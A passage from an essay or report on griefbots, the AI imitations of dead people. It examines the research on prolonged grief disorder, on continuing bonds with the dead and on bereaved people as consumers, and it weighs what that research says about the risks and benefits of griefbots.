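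The lower figure comes from *Prevalence of prolonged grief disorder in adult bereavement* (Lundorff, Holmgren and colleagues, 2017). They pooled 14 studies with 8,035 participants, most of them bereaved by nonviolent deaths, and put the plausible range at 6.8 to 14.0 percent. The studies used older definitions of the disorder. Only half used probability sampling, in which researchers choose at random whom to approach, and few checked whether people who declined to take part differed from those who agreed.

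In *The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder in bereaved individuals following unnatural losses*, Djelantik, Smid and colleagues (2020) pooled 25 articles on deaths by accident, disaster, suicide or homicide. They estimated that nearly half of people bereaved in these ways have prolonged grief disorder, but the share could be anywhere from 33.6 to 65.4 percent. They advise caution because the studies used such different methods.

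Measured rates of prolonged grief disorder depend heavily on how researchers find their participants. Comtesse, Smid and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-national analysis of the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder*, collected 34 samples from 16 countries, all assessed by the current definitions. The average rate was 5 percent in probability samples and 16 percent in the others. Two German probability samples had rates of 3.4 and 4.2 percent, while seven Dutch samples, none of them random, ranged from 10 to 34 percent. Two of the Dutch samples consisted almost entirely of people bereaved by unnatural deaths, which explains some of the gap, but it is hard to believe that the true rates in the two countries differ so much.

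A likelier explanation is that people in severe grief are more likely to volunteer for a study of grief. Eisma (2026) makes this argument in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*, responding to *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*. In that paper, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) pooled 13 studies and estimated a prevalence of 24 percent. At least ten of the studies used convenience samples, six used questionnaires designed for older definitions, and one Chinese sample with a very high rate seems to have been included twice. Eisma puts the rate in representative samples at 3 to 4 percent.

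Even that may be too high. Most of these studies rely on questionnaires, and Stroebe, Schut and Eisma (2024) argue in *On the Classification and Reporting of Prolonged Grief* that counting everyone who scores above a cut-off, without a clinician's judgement, probably overstates how common the disorder is.

Some groups are at much higher risk of prolonged grief than average. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, report a large meta-analysis in which the strongest predictor was intense grief before the death, as when someone cares for a husband with dementia for years. Other predictors were depression, a violent or sudden death, the loss of a child or partner, low income and education, being a woman, and an anxious attachment style. People with this attachment style are roughly the fearful, insecure people who Robert Neimeyer thinks could become addicted to griefbots. Djelantik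 and colleagues found higher rates of prolonged grief after the death of an only child and after violent killings, and lower rates as time passed.

A griefbot company could know several of these risk factors. If a mother uploads her only son's messages and writes in the description that someone killed him, the company has enough information to tell that she is at high risk of prolonged grief.

### What share of buyers might have the disorder

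A company's customers aren't a random sample of the bereaved, so even a fairly rare disorder could be common among them. The calculation below is illustrative, because nobody has measured its most important number.

The 9.8 percent figure implies that 98 of every 1,000 bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder. If one in ten of the other 902 buys a griefbot, and people with the disorder are three times as likely to buy one, there will be about 90 buyers without the disorder and 29 with it. People with the disorder would then be about 25 percent of buyers. This percentage doesn't depend on the one-in-ten rate. If *p* is the share of bereaved people who have the disorder and *r* is how many times as likely they are to buy as those without it, their share of buyers is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

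| Share of bereaved people with the disorder | Half as likely to buy | Equally likely | Three times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (representative samples) | 2% | 4% | 11% |
| 9.8% (pooled, mostly nonviolent deaths) | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 49% (pooled, unnatural deaths) | 32% | 49% | 74% |

Using the rate from representative samples, the share of buyers with the disorder falls from 25 percent to 11 percent. The share could be far higher for a company that mostly served people bereaved by suicide or murder. These customers' share of revenue may also differ from their share of buyers. At the 9.8 percent rate, they would provide about 39 percent of subscription income if they also stayed subscribed twice as long as other customers.

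The assumed factor of three could be too high or too low. Researchers could estimate it by following a random sample of bereaved people, assessing their grief regularly and recording who buys a griefbot. A company could get an answer sooner by giving new customers a validated questionnaire, such as the 22-item one that Treml and colleagues used, and comparing their scores with those of non-buyers who had suffered similar losses equally long ago. The customers would have to fill it in before their first conversation with the griefbot, since using it might change their answers.

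People in the German sample had been bereaved for an average of eight and a half years. If most griefbot customers instead buy in the first few months after a loss, hardly any will have the disorder at that point, and it would be more useful to know how many go on to develop it.

### Yearning and avoidance

Yearning is painful, but people don't simply try to escape it. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* points out that intrusive memories in post-traumatic stress disorder generally bring fear or horror, whereas longing for a dead person often involves happy memories. A woman may look through photographs of her dead mother every night even though they make her cry.

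A griefbot could strengthen this habit. She feels the longing, opens the app, reads a reply that sounds like her mother and feels better for a while. The relief makes her more likely to open the app the next time she feels the longing. If the conversation leaves her missing her mother more than before, the longing returns sooner. A notification can start the cycle when she is thinking about something else, and pressure to stay when she says goodbye can prolong it.

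Some brain imaging evidence fits this account. In 2008 Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues scanned 23 women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer, 11 of whom had what researchers then called complicated grief. The women looked at pictures of the relative who had died and words connected with the death. In both groups, these reminders activated brain regions associated with pain. Only the women with complicated grief also showed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and this activity was stronger in women who reported more yearning.

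This study was small and measured the women only once, so it can't show whether the brain response caused the lasting grief or resulted from it. The nucleus accumbens also responds to many things people aren't addicted to. Still, other researchers have since compared prolonged grief to addiction, with the mourner continuing to seek contact with the dead. In 2023 Eisma described a trial then under way to test whether naltrexone, a drug used to treat addiction, reduces yearning. Critics worry that it would also weaken the mourner's attachment to living people.

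Manevich and Haber write that it is "not yet empirically established" whether conversations with a griefbot set off the same process. They cite a study in which people who wanted to keep up a digital bond with the dead had more severe symptoms about five months later. But the predictor in that study was the wish for a bond, and people who grieve most intensely may wish for it most.

Only the DSM-5-TR list includes avoidance, which means avoiding reminders that the person is dead. Someone can avoid these reminders and still seek out the person who died. A widow may be unable to sort through her husband's clothes or visit his grave, yet play his old voicemails every evening. A griefbot in first-person mode that talks about what "we" should do this weekend could give her a sense of his company with few reminders that he is dead. If grieving means slowly learning that someone is gone, as O'Connor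 believes, spending evenings with the griefbot could slow that learning.

Avoidance might also keep people away from griefbots. An imitation that gets a dead person's jokes slightly wrong reminds the user of the death, and so does a form that asks for its date. If many people with the disorder avoid such reminders, they could be less likely than others to buy a griefbot, and the left-hand column of the table would apply.

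### What the treatment trials found

The best-known treatment for prolonged grief disorder aims to reduce avoidance and includes an imagined conversation with the dead person. Katherine Shear and colleagues developed it, calling it complicated grief treatment, and have tested it in three randomised trials.

The first trial, in 2005, compared the grief treatment with interpersonal psychotherapy, an established treatment for depression, in 95 people. Wellbery, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that among people not taking antidepressants, 42 percent responded to the grief treatment and 19 percent to the other therapy. Among those taking antidepressants, the figures were 59 and 40 percent. The second trial, in 2014, made the same comparison in 151 older adults. About 70 percent improved with the grief treatment and 32 percent with the other therapy, and MDedge reports that these rates persisted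 six months later.

*Optimizing Treatment of Complicated Grief* (Shear, Reynolds and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest trial, with 395 participants, half of whom had been bereaved for more than 2.3 years. Everyone took either the antidepressant citalopram or a placebo, and half of each group also received the grief therapy. Evaluators who didn't know who had received the therapy judged 82.5 percent of those given therapy and placebo to be much or very much improved, compared with 54.8 percent of those given only the placebo. Citalopram did not improve grief significantly more than the placebo did, but it eased depression in patients who also received the therapy.

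More recently, researchers have tested online treatment, with mixed results. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* (2025) compared an online programme with therapy by video call in 31 people. Symptoms fell considerably in both groups, but half of the online group and a third of the video group dropped out. In *Treating prolonged grief disorder with CBT for insomnia*, de Lang, de Jong and colleagues (2026) write that even the best treatments produce a worthwhile improvement in only about half of patients and can be emotionally taxing. Their estimate is lower than Shear and colleagues' 82.5 percent, perhaps partly because researchers define improvement differently.

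The imagined conversation comes late in the 16 weekly sessions of Shear's treatment. The first three sessions cover the patient's history and goals, and she brings someone close to her to one of them. In sessions four to nine, she goes back over the death in her imagination and returns to places and activities she has been avoiding. She talks to the dead person only in the last six sessions, with the therapist beside her, and supplies the replies herself.

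Defenders of griefbots can fairly argue from this that talking to the dead can be part of getting better. But the trials tested the whole course of therapy, so we can't tell from them how much the conversation contributed. A griefbot also reverses several conditions of the therapy. It is available on the first night, before the mourner has faced anything she is avoiding, and software writes the other half of the conversation. A company that charges by the month loses money when the conversations end, whereas a therapist plans for the sessions to end.

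The trials also show that if a company reported that most of its users feel better, this would be weak evidence that its product helped them. In the 2016 trial, more than half of the people given placebo alone improved, though they received only some sympathetic attention and information about grief, not grief therapy. In *Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* (2025), a trial with older people, grief eased in 63 percent of those offered an online programme and 62 percent of the comparison group.

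Accusations that griefbots cause prolonged grief disorder need the same caution. If a quarter of a company's customers turned out to have the disorder, the griefbot might have caused it, or people who already had it might have been more likely to buy. None of these prevalence surveys or treatment trials involved a griefbot, so they can't show that any product causes the disorder. A company could find out more by randomly assigning willing customers to get access either now or in six months and comparing the two groups' grief in the meantime. It could also test particular designs, such as by giving half of its users a version that never messages first. Shear and colleagues excluded people whose suicidal plans required hospital care, and a griefbot trial would probably have to do the same, so it would have no results for some of the people griefbot critics worry about most.

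## Research on continuing bonds with the dead

In the last weeks of Shear's treatment, patients hold an imagined conversation with the person who died. For most of the twentieth century, psychiatrists would probably have found this odd, because they believed people recover from grief by detaching themselves from the dead.

### From letting go to staying attached

Freud (1917), in *Mourning and Melancholia*, described mourning as a kind of work. In his account, someone who loves a person ties emotional energy, which he called libido, to many separate memories and hopes. After the death, she has to accept reality and withdraw that energy. She resists, and in extreme cases she turns away from reality and clings to the dead person by hallucinating. Normally she gives way, but slowly, calling up each memory and hope in turn and detaching herself from it. When she has finished, "the ego becomes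 free and uninhibited again". On this theory, paying for a griefbot looks rather like clinging to the dead person by hallucinating.

Freud's own grief didn't follow the theory. Klass and Steffen, in *Continuing Bonds in Bereavement*, point out that his essay describes nobody who had finished mourning. They also quote a letter he wrote nine years after his daughter Sophie died, telling a friend whose child had just died that the acute grief would pass, but that "one will remain unconsoled, never find a substitute".

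His followers were less doubtful. In 1944 the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann (not the Lindemann who wrote about griefbots) taught that the task of grief was to cut the bond with the dead so the survivor could form new bonds. Clinicians came to see a lasting attachment as a sign of illness and a widow's dating again as evidence that she was over her grief.

Contrary to the theory, several researchers reported in the 1980s that people who seemed to be coping well hadn't cut their bonds with the dead, and that many said the relationship helped them cope. Dennis Klass, who was doing fieldwork with a self-help group of bereaved parents, tried various theories on what the parents told him, gave up on the conventional ones, and found a better match in Japanese ancestor rituals, as he and Steffen recount in a published conversation. In 1996 Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman published *Continuing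 Bonds*, which argued that many mourners keep a relationship with the dead and that this is a normal part of grief. Within a few years most psychologists agreed.

A continuing bond may be a feeling that the dead person is in the room, a belief that they still influence events, or a habit of trying to live up to their standards. The bond can also change, so a daughter who argued with her mother for thirty years may feel on better terms with her after her death.

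These observations established that bonds are common among people who are doing well, but not that the bonds made them well. Klass and Steffen write that it was tempting to move from calling bonds pathological to calling them normal, and then to calling them good. In 2006 Klass reminded colleagues that the book had never meant to replace one simple prescription with another.

### Moving between loss and ordinary life

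In their 1999 dual-process model, Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut describe grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding a life. People face the loss when they yearn, cry or go over what happened, and they rebuild when they learn new skills, make friends or work out who they are without the person who died. A widow might spend the morning with old photographs and the afternoon on the tax return her husband always did. Stroebe and Schut argue that she needs both, and that someone who gets stuck in either is at greater risk of prolonged grief.

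The effect of a griefbot may therefore depend on how the person is already grieving. A man who has worked late every night since the funeral to avoid thinking about his wife might benefit from an hour with an imitation of her, but a woman who already spends every evening with her mother's letters probably wouldn't benefit from an imitation of her mother.

It isn't clear whether talking to a griefbot is a way of facing the loss or of rebuilding one's life. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, count keeping up a bond as a way of facing the loss. But someone who chats with a griefbot of her dead mother about what to cook on Sunday may be doing neither.

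The effect of thinking about the dead also depends on how long ago the loss was. In an unpublished study that Mary-Frances O'Connor described to Scientific American, widows and widowers tracked their daily ups and downs. At first, thoughts of their spouses brought more grief than they felt on other days. After two years, most reported less grief than average when they thought of them. A 2004 study by Field and Friedrichs also found that continuing bonds were associated with negative mood soon after the loss and with positive mood later. So the widower in case B is at a stage when reminders of his wife are especially likely to hurt. An advert that promises him comfort from hearing her voice may be describing how he would feel in two years' time.

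### What researchers found when they measured bonds

Researchers often distinguish two kinds of bond. In an internalised bond, the dead person is a source of guidance and security. For example, a son might ask himself what his father would have advised, and then make his own decision. In an externalised bond, the mourner senses the dead person as if they were present, for instance by hearing their voice in the hall.

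Field and Filanosky (2010), in *Continuing bonds, risk factors for complicated grief, and adjustment to bereavement*, surveyed 502 bereaved people online. Externalised bonds were more common, and internalised bonds less common, among people who had lost someone violently or felt responsible for the death. Of the two, only internalised bonds were associated with personal growth.

Later results don't clearly show that one kind of bond is healthy and the other harmful. For *Still With Me?* (2022), Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues gave a German version of the same questionnaire to 364 bereaved people. The answers again separated into the two kinds, and externalised bonds were again related to the cause of death and to feelings of responsibility. But both kinds correlated strongly with the severity of grief and with growth, so a mourner can apparently suffer more than others and also grow more.

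*The impact of continuing bonds following bereavement* (Hewson, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) gives the broadest picture. It is a systematic review of 79 studies (34 qualitative, 38 quantitative and seven both) with about 13,366 participants. Most people found their bonds comforting, and a minority found them distressing. The size of that minority varied. In one study of people bereaved by suicide, 4.8 percent considered their spiritual experiences of the dead person harmful. In another, 26.4 percent of mothers who had lost a child associated the objects they had kept with greater distress.

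Several studies in the review found more distress, post-traumatic symptoms and complicated grief among people with externalised bonds. One study found growth after both kinds of bond, while another found it only after internalised ones. Keeping possessions was associated with more intense grief than keeping memories was. Few people would conclude from this that a widow should throw away her husband's watch, so such findings should be interpreted with caution.

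Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen (2022) reviewed 15 studies in *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* and found that people mostly described good experiences of their bonds with the person who died. Thirteen of the studies were qualitative and the two quantitative ones were poor, so the review is better evidence of how people experience these bonds than of how the bonds affect them.

### Why a correlation can't settle the matter

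If people who hear the dead person's voice grieve more intensely than people who don't, the voice might be keeping their grief going. But intense grief might instead cause them to hear the voice, or a third factor, such as a violent death, might cause both.

An invented example illustrates the last possibility. Suppose that among 100 people bereaved by violence, 50 percent hear the voice and 40 percent have severe grief, while among 100 people bereaved in other ways, 10 percent hear it and 10 percent have severe grief. Suppose also that hearing the voice makes no difference to grief within either group. Severe grief would then affect 21 of the 60 people who hear the voice (35 percent) and 29 of the 140 who don't (about 21 percent), so a survey that ignored the cause of death would make hearing the voice look harmful.

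Part of the correlation may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. Some researchers have counted yearning as a form of bond, and it is also a core symptom of prolonged grief disorder. Some researchers conclude that a bond is just one of the forms grief takes.

In *Continuing bonds in adjustment to bereavement*, Stroebe, Abakoumkin and colleagues (2012) assessed 60 widows and widowers three times in the first two years after their loss. Those who lost a spouse unexpectedly and kept strong bonds were coping worst, and this didn't change. Those who had expected the death and kept strong bonds suffered at first but improved. People with weaker bonds did better whether or not they had expected the death.

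This is some of the best evidence that strong bonds could be a problem for people bereaved suddenly, but it is weak evidence that the bonds caused the harder grief. People who had been very close to their partners may have had both stronger bonds and harder grief, and dividing 60 people by both bond and type of death leaves few in each group. In a more recent study in Hewson and colleagues' review, people who sensed the dead person's presence had more loneliness, prolonged grief and post-traumatic symptoms at six months. But by 18 months their distress had fallen in much the same way as other people's. If the experience itself kept grief going, the difference between the two groups should probably have grown.

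The effects of griefbots should eventually be easier to establish than the effects of the bonds that people form by themselves, because researchers could test griefbots in a randomized trial but can't randomly assign widows to experiences such as hearing a dead husband's voice.

### Ritual contact with the dead

Most of this research describes white, Christian women. In Hewson and colleagues' review, 73 percent of participants were women, and most of the studies took place in the United States or Britain. Many participants hid their bonds because they expected others to think they were ill, and mourners in one study said "people think I'm crazy".

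In some cultures, maintaining a bond with the dead can be a family duty. Many Japanese households keep an altar where they greet their dead and make them offerings, and the Obon festival each summer welcomes the ancestors home. In one study in the review, mourners recited the Quran to seek forgiveness for the dead person and ease their way into the afterlife. A widow who tells her dead husband the day's news might seem devout to her neighbours in one country and unwell in another, and both diagnostic manuals allow for such cultural differences.

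But religious belief doesn't always make contact with the dead comforting. One person bereaved by suicide feared that the woman who had died "may be stuck in limbo and unhappy". If a griefbot makes up an answer about the afterlife, it could seriously harm a user who believes in one, or it could greatly comfort them with an answer no priest or imam would endorse.

Supporters of griefbots can reasonably cite ancestor rituals as proof that regular contact with the dead is compatible with a normal life. They can add that a family buys its altar and can use it every day, so neither a price nor constant access makes contact unhealthy. But the comparison doesn't extend to a griefbot's replies, because a family at an altar supplies both sides of the conversation with the help of a shared tradition, while a griefbot produces answers that neither the user nor her tradition has written.

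### Whether a healthy bond makes a healthy griefbot

Krueger and Osler, who came up with the example of Stella, argue that a griefbot can preserve "habits of intimacy" through a kind of make-believe, in which the user talks as if the dead person were there. Hatherley and colleagues build on this to defend griefbots in therapy, arguing that they only extend methods therapists already use. A patient might talk to a griefbot instead of an empty chair, or make one with her therapist, much as some patients now draw the dead person or compile a scrapbook. Hatherley and colleagues accept that there isn't yet enough evidence to establish that this works or is safe. They rely on the therapist to reduce the risks, and a company that uses their argument to sell a monthly subscription removes that safeguard.

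Supporters of griefbots are right that plenty of people who are coping well keep a bond with the dead. To conclude that a griefbot is good for its buyer, they also have to show that these bonds help people, that talking to a griefbot is similar in the ways that matter, and that it stays similar when a company controls the conversation. Research on continuing bonds hasn't settled whether the bonds help, and most of it isn't about griefbots.

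The 2026 systematic review *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* reports reductions in grief and depressive symptoms, but its 30 articles cover online therapy, support groups and memorial pages as well as chatbots. Benefits from an online support group are weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot that imitates someone's dead husband.

The most obvious difference is that a griefbot answers back. A son who wonders what his father would have said has to work out the answer, and in doing so he makes his father's advice part of his own judgement, which is roughly what researchers mean by an internalised bond. If he asks a griefbot, he can skip that work, but he may also get an answer he wouldn't have thought of. The Dadbot's reply "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive" softened the Scientific American writer's view of the father.

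Therapists also ask patients to imagine the dead person as different from how they were in life. Robert Neimeyer sometimes has patients picture the person beside them, healed of the mental and physical pain they carried. A griefbot tuned on a cruel father's messages may reproduce his cruelty. Hewson and colleagues found that conflict before the death and unfinished business were both associated with more distressing bonds, so a more accurate griefbot could be worse for some customers.

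A griefbot also invents things. Manevich and Haber suggest that new sentences in the dead person's voice may create a stronger sense of presence than old recordings, but with a greater risk of misrepresenting the person. Mourners' own memories can be inaccurate too, since many dwell on the dead person's good qualities and pass over the rest, but they usually have other people to correct them. The sociologist Tony Walter thought that mourners build a lasting account of the dead mainly by talking with others who knew them. An old friend can point out that the dead person never liked tulips, but a griefbot can't unless someone has told it, and its inventions may blur into the user's memories.

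Unlike an inner bond, such as a son's sense of what his father would have said, a griefbot can disappear. Photographs can be lost too, but a company can also decide to discontinue a griefbot. One study in Hewson and colleagues' review found that people who used online memorials worried less about forgetting, but feared losing the person again if somebody deleted the content. Manevich and Haber call this a "secondary loss". A technical failure, a change of policy or the closure of a company could cause it.

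A company's ownership of the griefbot matters most when the user wants to stop. Several studies in the review describe mourners whose distress eased when they disengaged from a bond that had become painful. A mourner can do this with a photograph by putting it in a drawer. The woman in case C is trying to do much the same when the imitation of her mother asks her to stay. In another study, parents who felt a connection with their dead child took it as a sign that letting go was acceptable, and felt less guilty. The griefbot's plea suggests that letting go is unkind. Nothing in this research supports a message that makes it harder to take a break from a continuing bond.

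Evidence that a griefbot helps its users would not show whether the company manipulated them into buying it. Some people in the studies felt less guilt after consulting a medium to contact the dead. Their relief may have been real and lasting, but it is not evidence that the medium was honest about what she was selling.

### Whether a griefbot must block acceptance

Some critics reasonably worry that a griefbot could delay a mourner's acceptance of the death. The stronger claim, that it must do so, rests on the old assumption that nobody can accept a death while staying attached to the person who died.

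Many people seem to maintain a bond with the dead while accepting that they have died. Mourners in one of the studies Hewson and colleagues reviewed spoke of the dead as "somehow" or "almost" present. In another, parents imagined their dead children growing older. They knew the children were dead, and imagining a future for them was a way of living with that. If Krueger and Osler are right about make-believe, a griefbot user could be doing something similar.

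Critics can't simply apply the findings on externalised bonds to griefbots either. Field and Filanosky's category covers illusions and hallucinations of the dead, which people don't usually choose to have. A griefbot user chooses to upload the messages and type the question, and may also pay for the service. Her experience may need its own category. It resembles an externalised bond because the voice comes from outside her, and an internalised one because she may be looking for guidance.

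However, knowing that a griefbot is make-believe may not be enough. Hatherley and colleagues discuss what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, an automatic emotional response that persists despite conflicting with a person's beliefs. They describe Rebecca Nolan, who was building a griefbot of her father when she learned that her mother was dying. She was wary of the project from the start, but part of her thought that if it worked, she wouldn't have to lose her mother as well.

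According to a 2024 opinion article in Undark, a strong bond helps only when the mourner can make sense of the loss, and an imitation of the dead person might make that harder. Researchers could test this narrower claim. In studies reviewed by Hewson and colleagues, people who had made sense of the death benefited more from their bonds, which supports the first part. Whether an imitation makes a death harder to understand probably depends on the product. A griefbot that used a man's letters to answer his daughter's questions about his last illness might help her understand his death, but one that asked in his voice when she was next coming to visit would make that harder.

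## Studies of how bereaved people decide and spend

Grief may affect how well the widower in case B can judge an advert six days after his wife's death. Much of the research on bereaved people as customers is about funerals, which families usually have to buy quickly, often for the first time.

### What the NatCen review found

In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority was investigating the funeral market and commissioned the research institute NatCen to review evidence on whether people who arrange a funeral after a death are inherently vulnerable as customers. Windle, Dinos and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Consumer Vulnerability in the Funeral Market*, screened 7,141 titles and abstracts, read 175 papers in full and kept 39.

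The team scored each paper's quality out of nine and at first accepted only scores of eight or more. This left a shortage of papers on two topics central to the authority's question: how grief affects decisions and purchases, and how other strong emotions affect purchases. The team therefore lowered the minimum score to seven for those topics. Even then, only five of the 39 papers dealt directly with how bereaved people choose and buy funerals. Most of the others covered subjects such as organ donation, intensive care, miscarriage and dementia care. The team included them on the theory that fear, shock and guilt affect people much as grief does.

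Windle and colleagues conclude that grieving people take mental shortcuts, put decisions off, keep existing arrangements, or let someone else decide. Women who had miscarried asked clinicians, "What would you do?" Few funeral buyers compared prices or actively chose a funeral home. Instead, they went to the one their family had used before or to the nearest.

If mourners also avoid decisions about griefbots, the effect depends on whether they have to act to buy or to cancel. A family can't put off a funeral for long, but nobody has to buy a griefbot, so a widower who avoids decisions will probably ignore the advert. Once he has started a free trial that turns into a subscription, putting off cancelling costs him money every month.

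### Where its conclusions are stronger than its evidence

Windle and colleagues write in their summary that grief makes it "challenging (if not impossible)" for consumers to make informed decisions, and they call this an overarching consensus. The matching sentence in the main text leaves out "impossible" and cites two papers. One reports interviews with ten people who work in the funeral business, so it shows what sellers think of their customers' competence. The other is a postal survey of 1,139 bereaved Australians about their experiences with funeral directors, and it takes its statement that bereavement affects decision-making capacity from a 1995 article.

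The papers on other subjects don't fill the gap. In one, 50 people with a relative in intensive care answered a questionnaire about how they solve problems. Those already grieving more scored worse and were more impulsive and careless. But their relatives were still alive, and a medical emergency differs from a sale in many ways. In another, a review, people with strong emotional reactions were less likely to agree to organ donation, even when the dead person had wanted to donate. The reviewers took this as a sign that the families couldn't take in the wider situation. But the review also included interviews with people who had refused donation, most of whom had wanted to keep the body whole. They had a reason for refusing, whether or not it should have outweighed the dead person's wishes.

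Only two of the 39 papers tested people in a laboratory, and neither studied bereaved people. One studied police officers, paramedics and child protection workers under acute stress.

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the strong conclusion comes from one of the five funeral papers, McQuaid's 2013 study of American funeral buyers and directors. McQuaid thought most purchases involved so little reflection that they hardly counted as choices. He attributed this to buyers considering the funeral sacred, rather than to grief making them careless. They avoided comparing prices because looking for the cheapest coffin felt like an insult to the person who had died. They could have got the prices easily, since American funeral homes had to give them to anyone who asked.

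Grief probably impairs judgement. These studies don't show otherwise, and many of the mourners in them describe being bewildered. The review supports a weaker claim, that people arranging funerals often decide quickly, know little about what they are buying and rely heavily on the seller. This is reason to worry about how companies treat bereaved people, but it doesn't justify treating them as unable to choose.

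Windle and colleagues are more careful about remedies. The papers they reviewed proposed a central advice agency, better training for funeral staff, clearer information and more time to think, but hardly anyone had tested these ideas. Several of the ideas came from asking bereaved people what would have helped. The only randomised trial in the review gave 23 unpaid carers of people with dementia three one-hour visits from a coordinator trained in problem-solving. These carers coped better afterwards than 24 who had no visits, but the trial did not involve a bereavement or a purchase.

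### Mourners as vulnerable consumers

The Australian survey's statement rests on a 1995 article by the marketing scholars Gentry, Kennedy, Paul and Hill, whose work made mourners a subject for consumer research. They found that grief after a death in the family reduces people's ability, motivation and opportunity to carry out their usual roles. In a sale, these are separate problems. A widow may be unable to concentrate on a contract, not care what it costs, or have no time to look for another. A clearer contract would help if she has trouble concentrating, but would do little if she doesn't care about the cost.

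In *Mortality, morality and the marketplace*, Turley and O'Donohoe (2017) call this work pioneering and note that relatively few scholars followed it up in the next two decades. The field is so small that the same sources recur, and several recent publications making the same claim may all rely on the same old evidence. For example, Turley, who was also one of NatCen's outside experts, writes elsewhere that grief can significantly impair people's judgement, concentration and ability to assess risks, and cites another work from 1995 for this.

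Gentry later co-wrote a definition of consumer vulnerability that includes a person's circumstances as well as their state of mind. Circumstances matter here because a death changes a household's finances. Corden and Hirst (2013), in *Financial constituents of family bereavement*, describe British families whose income changed just as they faced funeral costs, bills and sometimes debts from a long period of care. Often someone also had to take on new financial responsibilities. A widow who signs a bad contract in this situation may be thinking clearly but lack experience, because her husband always dealt with the bank.

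Inexperience is likely to be an even bigger problem with griefbots than with funerals. Most people have been to a funeral and can ask a relative which firm to use. Few know anyone who can tell them whether an imitation of a dead husband is worth the monthly fee, or what happens to it if the company closes.

### Spending as a way of caring

Bereaved customers often feel that they are buying on behalf of the person who died. *Relational Spending in Funerals* (Whitley, Garcia-Rada and colleagues, 2022) examines how this affects the amount they spend. It begins with interviews of 15 Americans who had planned a funeral in the previous two years. One interviewee, Ezra, was choosing a coffin for his Jewish mother-in-law and knew that the plain pine box was the most authentic option for a religious burial. He and his family bought the next one up because the plain box made them uncomfortable. Another,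 Hope, had paid for her father's funeral but didn't want "that kind of money" spent on her own, because she would rather leave it to her children.

To see whether other people behave like this, the researchers examined 385 contracts signed between 2012 and 2014 at one funeral home in the southeastern United States. In 128, people had planned their own funerals in advance, and in the other 257, families had planned a funeral for someone who had just died. The families spent nearly $900 more on average, or about $470 more once the researchers allowed for price rises, the choice of burial or cremation, and several other factors. Spending varied so much within each group that the raw difference was only about a third of a standard deviation, and many families spent less than many of the people planning for themselves.

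The contracts alone can't show whether grief or care raised the families' spending, because the people buying for someone else were bereaved and those buying for themselves generally had no recent loss. The researchers therefore ran three online experiments, in which they randomly assigned people to plan either their own funeral or that of a close relative who had supposedly just died. Participants chose from priced options like those at the funeral home.

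| Who was choosing | Own funeral | Someone else's funeral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers (385 contracts) | $5,800 | $6,700 | $900 |
| People imagining a burial (391) | $6,200 | $7,300 | $1,100 |
| People imagining a cremation (387) | $3,000 | $3,700 | $700 |
| People imagining a burial paid for in one of three ways (1,128) | $6,300 | $7,500 | $1,200 |

*Average spending, rounded to the nearest $100.*

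In the last experiment, people chose a more expensive funeral for a relative than for themselves, whether the money was their own, a family member's or from an insurance payout. Even people who are calm and aren't arranging a real funeral think a parent should have a better coffin than they would buy for themselves, so the difference doesn't depend on fresh grief.

These experiments are good evidence against treating high spending as a symptom. They are weaker evidence that the motive is care, because they varied whose funeral it was and who paid, but not how much anyone cared. Guilt, or fear of what relatives would say, could produce the same pattern. Whitley and colleagues also mention social status and uncertainty about what the dead person would have wanted. The experiments don't rule out an effect of grief on real families, who may spend more out of love and also check the bill less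 carefully. It is also unclear which group spends the wrong amount, if either does, since people may spend too little on themselves.

A seller can still take advantage of a customer's care for the person who died. If comparing prices feels disloyal, a company can overcharge a customer who is thinking clearly, much as the tug captain overcharges a shipowner who knows all the facts. The company can also suggest that a cheaper choice shows less love. A family buying a coffin faces that suggestion once, but a griefbot customer could face it at every renewal and with every offer of a better voice.

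The wish to do right by the dead may raise spending on griefbots less than spending on funerals, because a funeral honours someone in front of other people, while a griefbot is usually private and mostly serves the person who pays for it. This wish may have a stronger effect when a customer wants to cancel, if stopping the payments feels like abandoning the person who died.

### Tests of memory and attention

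Giving bereaved people tasks is a more direct way to test whether grief impairs them. *Why do mothers never stop grieving for their deceased children?* compares bereaved mothers with a control group. The mothers did worse at learning a list of words, recalling fewer of them both immediately and after a delay, and more often "recognising" words that hadn't been on the list. They did about as well as the controls on tests of verbal fluency and working memory (holding information in mind while using it). The study was tiny, with seven people in one of its analyses of how grief related to learning, so it can't give a reliable estimate of how large such differences usually are.

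Problems like these could matter in a sale. A bereaved mother might understand a free trial well enough when it is explained to her, then forget when the charges begin or remember a promise that nobody made. That would be a reason to put the terms in writing and send a reminder, but it wouldn't show that she had weighed up the offer badly.

Attention may also change in people with prolonged grief. *Avoidance of Bereavement-Related Stimuli in Chinese Individuals Experiencing Prolonged Grief* describes a dot-probe task, in which two items appear briefly on a screen and a dot then replaces one of them. People respond faster when the dot appears where they were already looking, so reaction times show which item had their attention. Participants with prolonged grief tended to avoid material related to bereavement. This fits the avoidance in the DSM-5-TR criteria, but it is weak evidence about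 how they would decide whether to buy a subscription.

Larger studies often rely on self-reports. Smith and Ehlers (2021), in *Prolonged grief and posttraumatic stress disorder*, surveyed 647 people bereaved for at least six months and sorted them by probable diagnosis. People more troubled by their memories of the loss were more likely to have prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or both. Those with prolonged grief also reported more such memories, and more negative thoughts about the loss, than those with post-traumatic stress alone. So people with prolonged grief remember and interpret a death differently from people with ordinary grief. Someone with all of these thoughts could still recognize that a contract was a bad deal.

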